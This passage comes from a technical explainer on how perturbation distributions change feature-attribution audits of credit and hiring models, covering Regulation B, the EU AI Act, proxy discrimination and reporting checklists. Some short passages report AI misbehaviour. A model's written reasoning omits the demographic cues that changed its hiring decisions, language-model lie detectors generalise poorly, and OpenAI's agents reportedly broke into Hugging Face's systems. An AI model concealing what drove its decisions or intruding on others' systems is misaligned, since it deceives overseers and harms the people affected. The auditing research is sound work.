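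She can't learn what to do next from either comparison. She needs two more points, which would take either $20,000 more income or about $6,700 less debt. Paying off debt may well be easier, although income ranks first in the comparison with all applicants. To advise her, the bank would have to search over the changes she could actually make.

### What the law requires

American law narrows a lender's choice of comparison group but leaves more than one option. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, sets out what a refusal notice must contain. *Comment for 1002.9*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation, describes two acceptable methods for choosing the reasons for refusal. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for people who scored at or slightly above the pass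 mark, or below the average for all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either one.

The commentary does not mention the average for all approved applicants. Suppose the people who barely passed earn $51,000 and owe $7,000 on average, for a score of 3. Compared with them, the refused applicant loses 1.1 points for income and 0.9 for debt. Both methods in the commentary then rank income first, while the comparison with all approved applicants gives a different order. But the people who barely passed might instead earn $48,000 and owe $6,000 on average, which also gives a score of 3. She would then lose 0.8 points for income and 1.2 for debt, and the two acceptable methods would disagree.

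With only two inputs, the bank could avoid the problem by listing both. The comparison group matters more for a model with 50 inputs, because a notice gives only the principal reasons, and the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. A factor that ranks third against one group and seventh against another could appear in the notice or be left out, depending on which group is used.

The two methods were designed for scorecards that assign points to each factor separately. For such a scorecard, subtracting the group's average points for a factor from the applicant's points gives that factor's interventional Shapley value, with the group as the background data. If the inputs interact, the factors don't have separate points, so the lender has to choose an attribution method as well as a comparison group. The commentary offers little guidance on choosing the method.

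It does restrict the choice of value function, because the reasons must relate only to factors the system actually scored. Conditional values can credit inputs the model ignores, as they did with spending in the income-only model, so they are a poor basis for these notices.

The European Union's AI Act contains a similar right but defines it in much less detail. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most systems in the Act's Annex III, which includes credit scoring, as the leasing industry federation Leaseurope notes. Article 86 doesn't specify a method or a comparison group, so its wording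 doesn't stop a bank from choosing whichever group gives the more convenient reason.

It is also uncertain whether a refused applicant could rely on Article 86 before December 2027, because the right applies only to high-risk systems and the rules defining them do not yet apply. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) had given consumers the same date for the right. The AI Omnibus, an amendment adopted in summer 2026, left Article 86's date unchanged but postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the duties attached to them, until 2 December 2027.

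In the amended text from the Council of the EU (2026), the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the classification rules take effect only if their design later changes significantly. A private bank that was using its scoring model before then may therefore not owe applicants an explanation under Article 86 until it significantly changes the model's design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

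### Protected attributes and their proxies

Suppose a form records which of two equally large groups an applicant belongs to, and whether she lives in the north or the south of the city. The model gives 10 points for living in the north and ignores the group. But 90% of group A live in the north, compared with 10% of group B, so the average score is 9 in group A and 1 in group B. Two applicants from group B get these attributions:

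| Home | Score | Group, interventional | Neighbourhood, interventional | Group, conditional | Neighbourhood, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0 | 0 | −5 | −2 | −3 |
| North | 10 | 0 | +5 | −2 | +7 |

An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses the group should rely on the interventional zeros, because changing the recorded group never changes a score. The conditional −2 arises because knowing that someone belongs to group B lowers her expected score from 5 to 1. Even the applicant in the north gets the −2, although she has the highest possible score. An auditor who took it as evidence that the software uses the group field would wrongly accuse the bank.

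The auditor can answer this question without Shapley values. She switches the recorded group on each application, leaves the other fields alone and looks at how each score changes. She looks at individual changes because increases for some people and decreases for others could cancel out in an average.

The zeros are misleading if the question is whether the model disadvantages group B. The bank could truthfully report that group membership has an attribution of zero for every applicant, even though group B scores 8 points lower on average. Removing group membership from the form would not help, because the neighbourhood carries nearly the same information. A developer can also produce such zeros on purpose, as Frye and colleagues did for sex in their census network.

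Conditional values can show that scores and groups are related, but not whether the relationship is unfair. Suppose the model gave its 10 points for a clean repayment record instead of a northern address, and 90% of group A and 10% of group B had clean records. Every number in the table would stay the same. Yet many people would object to the model that uses addresses and accept the one that uses repayment records. The models differ in the justification for using the input, which no perturbation distribution can provide.

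Interventional values can reveal a proxy if the auditor examines more than the protected attribute's attribution. The thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* proposes training a classifier to guess people's group from the attributions of the model's inputs. In this example, the neighbourhood's attribution is always +5 or −5, and guessing group A for +5 and group B for −5 would be right 90% of the time. According to the thesis, this test can also catch a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, leaving the groups' average scores equal.

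The classifier would be just as accurate for the model based on repayment records, so it cannot separate legitimate inputs from proxies. Another method in the thesis, CONDOR, tries to do so using the auditor's list of features that are relevant to the task. It removes from both the model's ranking and the protected attribute whatever those features can predict, then tests whether the remainders are associated. If the auditor lists neighbourhood as relevant, nothing remains and the model passes, whereas the whole gap remains if she leaves it out. The verdict here therefore depends entirely on her list, although the statistics are useful when there are dozens of features.

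Lawyers also disagree about whether a gap like this should count. A practice has a disparate impact if it is neutral on its face but falls more heavily on a protected group. In 2025 the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) objected that Congress had intended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to cover it, and was particularly concerned about the use of AI in judging creditworthiness. The interventional zeros would be strong evidence in the bank's favor if only the direct use of a protected attribute were unlawful, but they are almost no help in judging its liability if disparate impact counts too.

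### Changing the name on a résumé

Auditors of language models often test for discrimination by changing only the name on a résumé. Although each résumé has only two versions, the auditor still has to choose a distribution for the rest of the prompt, and that choice can change the result.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed how much the choice of distribution can matter. They took 111 real résumés from information technology, gave them names that suggested a race and a gender, and asked models whether to interview the candidate. They included one of four warnings against bias in every prompt and averaged the results over the four. With short, simple prompts, interview rates for Black and white candidates were nearly equal, in line with earlier studies.

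They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's description, the gap for the open model Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, leading commercial models at the time, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. Asking the commercial models to reason first removed the gap. Telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back, although that test used an older Claude model because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.

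Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description was the cause, but the gaps were about the same size after they deleted it. They have no other explanation for the direction.

In sensitivity analysis terms, the name interacts with the context, as $x_3$ interacts with $x_1$ in the Ishigami function. An audit measures the name's average effect over the contexts it includes. If the gap is 0 points in simple prompts and 9 in prompts with company details, an audit with equal numbers of each gives 4.5, which is wrong for employers who use either kind of prompt. An employer should therefore test the prompts it uses. Even the richer prompts in this study were only partly realistic, since they typically lacked a detailed job description.

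The models also responded to proxies. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of an alumni network, from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). With Meta's description in the prompt, open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. An employer who tested only names would conclude that anonymous résumés had solved the problem. A college also signals prestige and location, as Karvonen and Marks acknowledge, so the gap alone does not prove that the models were inferring race.

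Their better evidence comes from changing the models' activations. Using a separate synthetic dataset, they found the directions in which activations differ between the races and between the genders. They then moved each activation along those directions to the midpoint between the two groups. This cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, including the one with colleges. The replacement value mattered here as well, because setting activations to zero along the same directions left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers in some cases.

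Perturbing the prompt was necessary because the model's stated reasons did not reveal the influence of demographics. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, but it never mentioned race or gender in its written reasoning.

Later studies support the direction of these gaps more clearly than their size. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gave 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to recent ones, 24,024 paired job postings each and asked for a yes-or-no decision on a phone screen. The bias reversed direction between generations, and later models favoured Black-coded names by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Karvonen and Marks found bias in the same direction, but with much larger gaps. The 2026 study used one standardised system prompt, so it does not test whether company details would widen the gaps.

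A gap near zero can also hide a lot of individual unfairness. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries under different names. The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same, but the evaluative wording varied slightly with the name, mostly at the extremes and more so in open models. When another model made simulated hiring decisions from the summaries, the decisions were unstable in both directions and did not consistently disadvantage one group. Suppose changing the name turns 5% of rejections into interviews and the same number of interviews into rejections. The average gap is zero, so an audit that compares interview rates finds nothing, although the name decided the outcome for all of those candidates. Auditors should count the decisions that flip as well as the difference in rates.

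### When the population changes

A bank's applicants change over time, so background data from the model's training period can become misleading. Suppose the average debt of applicants has risen from $8,000 to $12,000 since the bank built its model. The refused applicant's debt of $10,000 contributed −0.6 against the old average but contributes +0.6 against the new one. A notice based on the old data could list her debt as a reason even though she owes less than the average current applicant. The commentary on Regulation B would allow this, because it lets lenders calculate the averages either when they develop the system or while they use it, but the recent average is better for a question about today's applicants.

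A bank may also want to know why its average prediction has changed. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) divides such a change among shifts in the make-up of the population. The method is easiest to follow for a single decision tree, a model that makes predictions using a series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose a tree predicts a 20% chance of approval for people without a job, 50% for people with a job who earn under $50,000, and 90% for everyone else.

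| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants with a job | 80% | 90% |
| Share of those earning under $50,000 | 50% | 25% |
| Average predicted chance of approval | 60% | 74% |

The tree has not changed, so the 14-point rise must come from the two shares. The average would have risen to 65% if only employment had changed, and to 68% if only incomes among people with jobs had changed. Averaging each factor's contribution over the two orders in which the changes could be made gives 5.5 points for employment and 8.5 for incomes.

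The method mixes the two populations by taking some shares from last year and the others from this year, so it too relies on a perturbation distribution. The second share is conditional on having a job so that each share can be changed on its own. Overall subgroup proportions must add up to 100%, so changing one would force an arbitrary adjustment to the rest. But a tree that split on income first would produce different shares, and so could lead to a different explanation of the same rise.

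Most deployed models are more complicated than one tree. For a forest of trees, Bewley and colleagues analyse each tree separately and add an "unexplained" term for changes that the tree's questions do not capture. They report the tree that leaves the least unexplained. In a forest that predicts whether breast tumours are malignant, the average prediction fell by 25.3 percentage points between patients from January 1989 and later ones. The best of the 100 trees left 0.4% of this fall unexplained, and the worst left 31.2%. The best tree attributed most of the fall to a larger share of cases with low scores on one measure of the cell nuclei. For a neural network, Bewley and colleagues train a new tree to keep the unexplained part small.

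A small unexplained part is reassuring, but other trees may explain nearly as much with different subgroups. Changes that the tree misses can also cancel out. And the method explains the predictions but doesn't show whether they are still correct. If approvals rose because more applicants report high incomes, the bank still has to find out whether those applicants repay their loans.

### Testing unusual inputs

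An audit limited to ordinary applications can miss faults in how the software handles bad data, as the blank spending field showed earlier. In this bank's model, the refused applicant's score would rise from 1 to 3,997 if a clerk typed her income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars.

A distribution for finding such faults only has to cover the cases that could cause trouble, and need not match how often they occur. The auditor should therefore report what the model did with each input rather than an average over the test, which has no useful meaning. If 50 of her 200 test inputs lead to a wrong approval, that does not mean the bank wrongly approves a quarter of its applicants. She also should not use these inputs to rank the features. Even a few incomes typed in dollars would make income account for almost all the variance in the scores, which would reflect the typing errors she had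 included rather than why the bank refuses people.

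## Checking and reporting an audit's dependence on the distribution

Even a precise question often leaves an auditor with several suitable distributions, like the two comparison groups that the commentary on Regulation B accepts. If the answer depends on which one she picks, readers of the audit need to know. Sensitivity analysts already vary the distribution and report what changes, and an auditor can adapt their practice in six steps:

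1. State the question in a sentence that names the comparison, such as "Which factors lowered this applicant's score compared with other applicants?"
2. List the distributions that could answer it, with a reason for each, before computing any attributions. An auditor who has seen the results can too easily find a reason to drop an awkward one.
3. Compute the attributions under every distribution on the list. If the model is slow, she can reweight existing runs, and a worst-case search can look for damaging distributions that she did not think of.
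4. Repeat each calculation with fresh random draws to measure the sampling error. A difference between distributions counts only if it is clearly larger than that.
5. Measure what share of the queries is off-manifold, and name the detector and its cutoff. *RelShap* (2026) points out that explanations filtered by such a detector may depend on how good the detector is.
6. Report which signs and ranks hold under every distribution, which reverse, and which remain undecided.

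### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model gives an applicant a score of 40, below the pass mark of 55, and the auditor asks which of three factors lowered the score compared with other applicants. The margins in the column headings are two standard errors, estimated from repeated draws of the background data.

| Background data | Income (±0.8) | Debt (±0.7) | Years in job (±1.1) | Off-manifold queries |
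|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year's applicants | −13.1 | +2.0 | −0.9 | 24% |
| Applicants when the bank built the model | −8.4 | −2.1 | +0.5 | 29% |
| This year's applicants who barely passed | −11.3 | −3.1 | −0.6 | 15% |
| This year's applicants, implausible combinations discarded | −12.6 | +1.4 | −0.8 | 0% |

Income lowered the score the most under all four distributions. Even allowing for sampling error, its smallest effect (7.6 points) is twice the largest effect of debt (3.8 points).

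Debt lowers the score compared with earlier applicants and with people who barely passed, but raises it compared with this year's applicants as a whole, who tend to owe more. Every value in the column is at least four standard errors from zero, so sampling error is very unlikely to be the cause of this reversal. Discarding the implausible combinations hardly changes the first row, so off-manifold queries are not the cause either.

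The results for years in the job are inconclusive because the sampling error is larger than every value in the column. Reducing the error to ±0.4 would take about eight times as many draws. If the averages stayed the same, the auditor would then have found a second reversal.

She should also be wary of trusting the sign of any estimate whose size barely exceeds its margin of error. If the errors in the table's twelve estimates are independent and normally distributed, there is about a 43% chance that at least one estimate is more than two standard errors from its true value.

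### How much the background sample matters

Sampling error can be large at common background sizes. SHAP's official documentation suggests 100 random rows of training data as an adequate background. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, tested sizes from 100 to 1,000 on a small neural network that predicts deaths in intensive care. At each size they drew 100 different backgrounds and explained the predictions for 13,476 patients. Increasing the background from 100 rows to 1,000 cut the variance of the attributions for age by a factor of about 14 and for heart rate by a factor of about 5.

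Yuan and colleagues also ranked the 21 variables by their total attributions and split the ranking into quarters. Each quarter mostly kept the same variables, with an average overlap of 0.87 at 100 rows and 0.92 at 1,000, where 1 is perfect. A stricter score, which measures whether neighbouring variables kept the same order, was 0.43 at 100 rows and 0.64 at 1,000. The top and bottom of the ranking were more stable than the middle.

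Those rankings combine explanations for thousands of patients, and explanations of single cases can vary much more. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran KernelSHAP five times on the same models, each time with a different background of 100 rows. For a transformer trained on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers and ten features, the top feature changed at least once in the five runs for 67.7% of the 9,000 test cases. Any two runs disagreed about which features belonged in the top three 49% of the time, and increasing the background to 1,600 rows only reduced this to 19%. The attributions changed little, but many were so close together that small changes reordered them. On two smaller datasets, the top feature changed for only 8% and 11% of cases.

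Even confident predictions could have unstable explanations. In a German credit dataset, the transformer gave one applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. Over five runs, the size of the loan ranked anywhere from first to sixth in importance, and the number of existing loans from second to eleventh. Part of this variation may come from KernelSHAP's sampling of feature subsets, because the dataset has too many features to try every subset.

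Replacing the background data with 100 cluster centres makes repeated runs agree much better, but it also changes the distribution. For a decision tree on the large credit dataset, Hwang and colleagues compared each run's top three features with those from the full training data. The top three differed in 89% of comparisons with cluster centres and in 6% with random rows. Comparing repeated runs measures sampling error, so it cannot detect this change. Using all the training data would remove the error from sampling the background, but calculation time grows in proportion to the number of rows.

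*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) shows one way to separate a real change from noise. It grouped age, a continuous feature, into bands, kept the prediction model fixed, and compared the change in age's attribution with the variation between repeated runs. The change exceeded this noise in all six conditions for KernelSHAP, where it was typically 2.4 to 59 times as large, but in only two for LIME. An auditor can make the same comparison when changing the background data.

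An applicant's explanation can rightly change even when the model behaves the same way near her. *VARSHAP* (2025) found that SHAP attributions for a fixed point changed when distant data changed, and treated this as a defect. That is fair if the question is how the model behaves near that point. But if the applicant wants to know how she compares with other applicants, her explanation should change when the data about those applicants changes.

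### When explanation methods disagree

Many data scientists run several explanation methods on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods, and 21 of them had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Almost all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable.

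Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that classifies news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same positions. For an image classifier, LIME and KernelSHAP produced rankings with a correlation of 0.90 when they used the same regions of each image, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. In a separate survey, 86% of responses about resolving disagreements described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted not knowing what to do.

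On a credit-risk model, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but the feature LIME ranked first was only eleventh in SHAP's ranking. Changing the model can matter as much as changing the explanation method. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets and found that models with equivalent predictions can get different attributions, mainly when the models are of different types. An auditor should therefore repeat the audit if the bank switches to another type of model, even one that makes the same decisions.

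Much of the disagreement between methods arises because they compute different quantities. Sarpong and Commey suggest checking three things before treating a disagreement as substantive: that the methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, that they use the same value function and baseline, and that the auditor has measured each method's approximation error against a longer calculation. Many published comparisons would fail the second check. If two methods pass all three checks and still disagree, the auditor has to explain why.

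### Stability under small changes to the input

Results from stability benchmarks can be mistaken for evidence that an explanation does not depend on the perturbation distribution. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) alters an image in one of five ways: rotating it by 15 degrees, shifting it by 20 pixels, brightening it, adding noise or compressing it. It keeps the original and altered images only if the network predicts the same class for both, since a changed prediction should have a changed explanation. It then compares the two attribution maps by visual similarity, rank correlation and the overlap of the 100 highest values, and averages the three scores.

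The benchmark covers about 70,000 images, four networks and four methods. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM scored 0.72, integrated gradients 0.46, GradientSHAP (a related method that uses random sampling) 0.43 and LIME 0.33. Grad-CAM also came first for every network on two other datasets that the networks were not trained on. Rotation and shifting lowered the scores more than brightening and noise did.

Two features of the design affect these scores. Grad-CAM's maps are enlarged from a grid of about 7 × 7 values, which smooths out small changes. The comparison, as the paper defines it, also does not rotate or shift the second map back, so a map that correctly followed a moving object would lose points. The paper also gives conflicting figures for how many pairs survived the filter. It reports an average of 63.3% for ImageNet, but the highest survival rates it lists for the five alterations average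 only 41%.

A high score would not show robustness to the distribution in any case, because the benchmark never varies it. Integrated gradients and GradientSHAP use a baseline of zeros throughout. If a model adds two points per thousand dollars of income, a $100 raise for the applicant who earns $40,000 changes her income's attribution by 0.2 points, whatever the baseline. Moving the baseline from zero to the average income changes that attribution from +80 to −20. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar themselves stress that a stable explanation can be consistently wrong.

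### A reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose that any study using additive attributions should report ten things:

1. the model and the exact output explained
2. what counts as a feature, and any processing of the attributions for display
3. the baseline or reference distribution
4. the value function or perturbation distribution
5. the path from the baseline, or the plan for sampling subsets of features
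6. which axioms the method satisfies
7. the number of samples, the random seeds and the uncertainty
8. a sanity check, such as whether the attributions change when the model's weights are randomised
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. the known failures that could affect this case

The third item requires a study to report the source and number of its background data rows. The fourth requires it to name the value function, such as interventional, conditional or single-baseline, so "We used SHAP" would not be enough. Sarpong and Commey offer the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

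One of their examples shows how a complete report can still mislead. It reports interventional values for a credit-risk model, computed with 1,000 reference samples from the training data, and lists the calculation as exact, with no sampling error. The calculation is exact for those 1,000 rows, but if they are a random sample of a larger dataset, another sample would give somewhat different attributions. The checklist also requires only the distribution used, so in the invented example, a report based on this year's applicants could complete all ten items without revealing that the effect of debt reverses.

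An audit should therefore also report the results under the other distributions on its list. Hwang and colleagues suggest a compact layout for repeated runs that gives each feature's median, lowest and highest attributions, its range of ranks, and how often it reached the top three. The same layout works for several distributions if the auditor keeps the variation between runs separate from the variation between distributions.

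### What the auditor can see

| Access | What the auditor can check | What she still cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether changing a field changes the score, and attributions under any distribution she can construct | Whether her inputs resemble real applications |
| Queries and data | Real comparison groups, correlations, off-manifold shares and changes since training | How the model computes its scores internally |
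| Queries, data and weights | Gradients, internal activations and as many runs as she can afford | Which comparison group suits the question |

An auditor who can only query the model may not be able to make enough queries for the full procedure. With ten features and 100 background rows, KernelSHAP can require about 100,000 queries to explain one applicant. Repeating that five times under each of four distributions would require about two million. Approximations reduce the number of queries but add sampling error.

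A routine audit may not need access to a model's weights. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), a large language model with a calculator and query access completed such an audit of networks that make clinical predictions. A short script did as well once a person knew what kind of problem to look for. The language model reported quirks left over from training as faithfully as the patterns the researchers had planted, so someone still had to judge which findings mattered.

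Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied an auditor's resources on three tasks. When the auditor estimated the gap between two groups' average predictions, extra queries and compute helped more than access to the model's internals. But the queries came from the same distribution that defined the true gap, and a real auditor without data would have to guess that distribution. Internals mattered more for detecting whether a developer had reported the model's real responses, a task on which an auditor using predictions alone did no better than chance.

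The third task was to detect lies by language models. Access to one hidden layer raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average. With full access and the most data, the detectors averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on other types. Their performance therefore depended heavily on the distribution of test cases, even when the auditor had full access to the model.

*Access Denied* (2025) reports that auditors still lack the tools and rules they need to obtain data. Audited companies can also restrict the questions auditors can ask. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had six days and seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved.

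It is good practice to agree on the questions and distributions beforehand, but the audited party should not control the list. A bank, for example, has an interest in the answer, so the regulator or whoever else is asking should choose the comparison group. The bank can supply the records and point out impossible combinations, but the auditor should draw the samples. An audited party may also exploit queries that look unlike real use, so the audit should include realistic ones.

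### The risk of inconclusive reports

An auditor who tries enough perturbation distributions will probably find some that give conflicting results. A bank could then use the conflict to dispute almost any unwelcome finding, and a regulator who has to decide a case cannot do much with the answer that the result depends on the distribution.

The risk is real, but the audit's question limits which distributions belong on the list. A baseline of zeros does not belong there just because the software offers one. Clear findings can also hold across distributions, as the one for income did in the invented example and the one for climate sensitivity did under 19 distributions in DICE. A reversal is often informative too. From the reversal for debt, the regulator learns that the applicant owes more than people who barely pass but less than most people who now apply. An audit with one distribution would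 have sounded more certain only because it left out one of these comparisons.

Some decisions need a single answer. A refusal notice, for instance, has to list its reasons. In such cases the auditor can name one main distribution in advance and use the others as checks, so that nobody can choose the most convenient result afterwards.

An auditor can also look for groups of cases where explanations from the different distributions agree. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) does this with an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data in two. On hourly bicycle rentals, up to three levels of splits reduced the disagreement between interventional and conditional measures to between 2% and 16% of its original size, depending on the model and the measure. The method works best when effects change abruptly, because gradual changes can require many groups.

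But the splits also narrow the comparison, because each group supplies its own background data. If the auditor compared the refused applicant only with people who owe about the same, the reversal would disappear, along with nearly all of debt's attribution. If no attribution keeps its sign or rank across the distributions that fit the question, she should report that the attributions do not answer it and use a more direct test, such as changing the debt on each application and counting how many decisions change.
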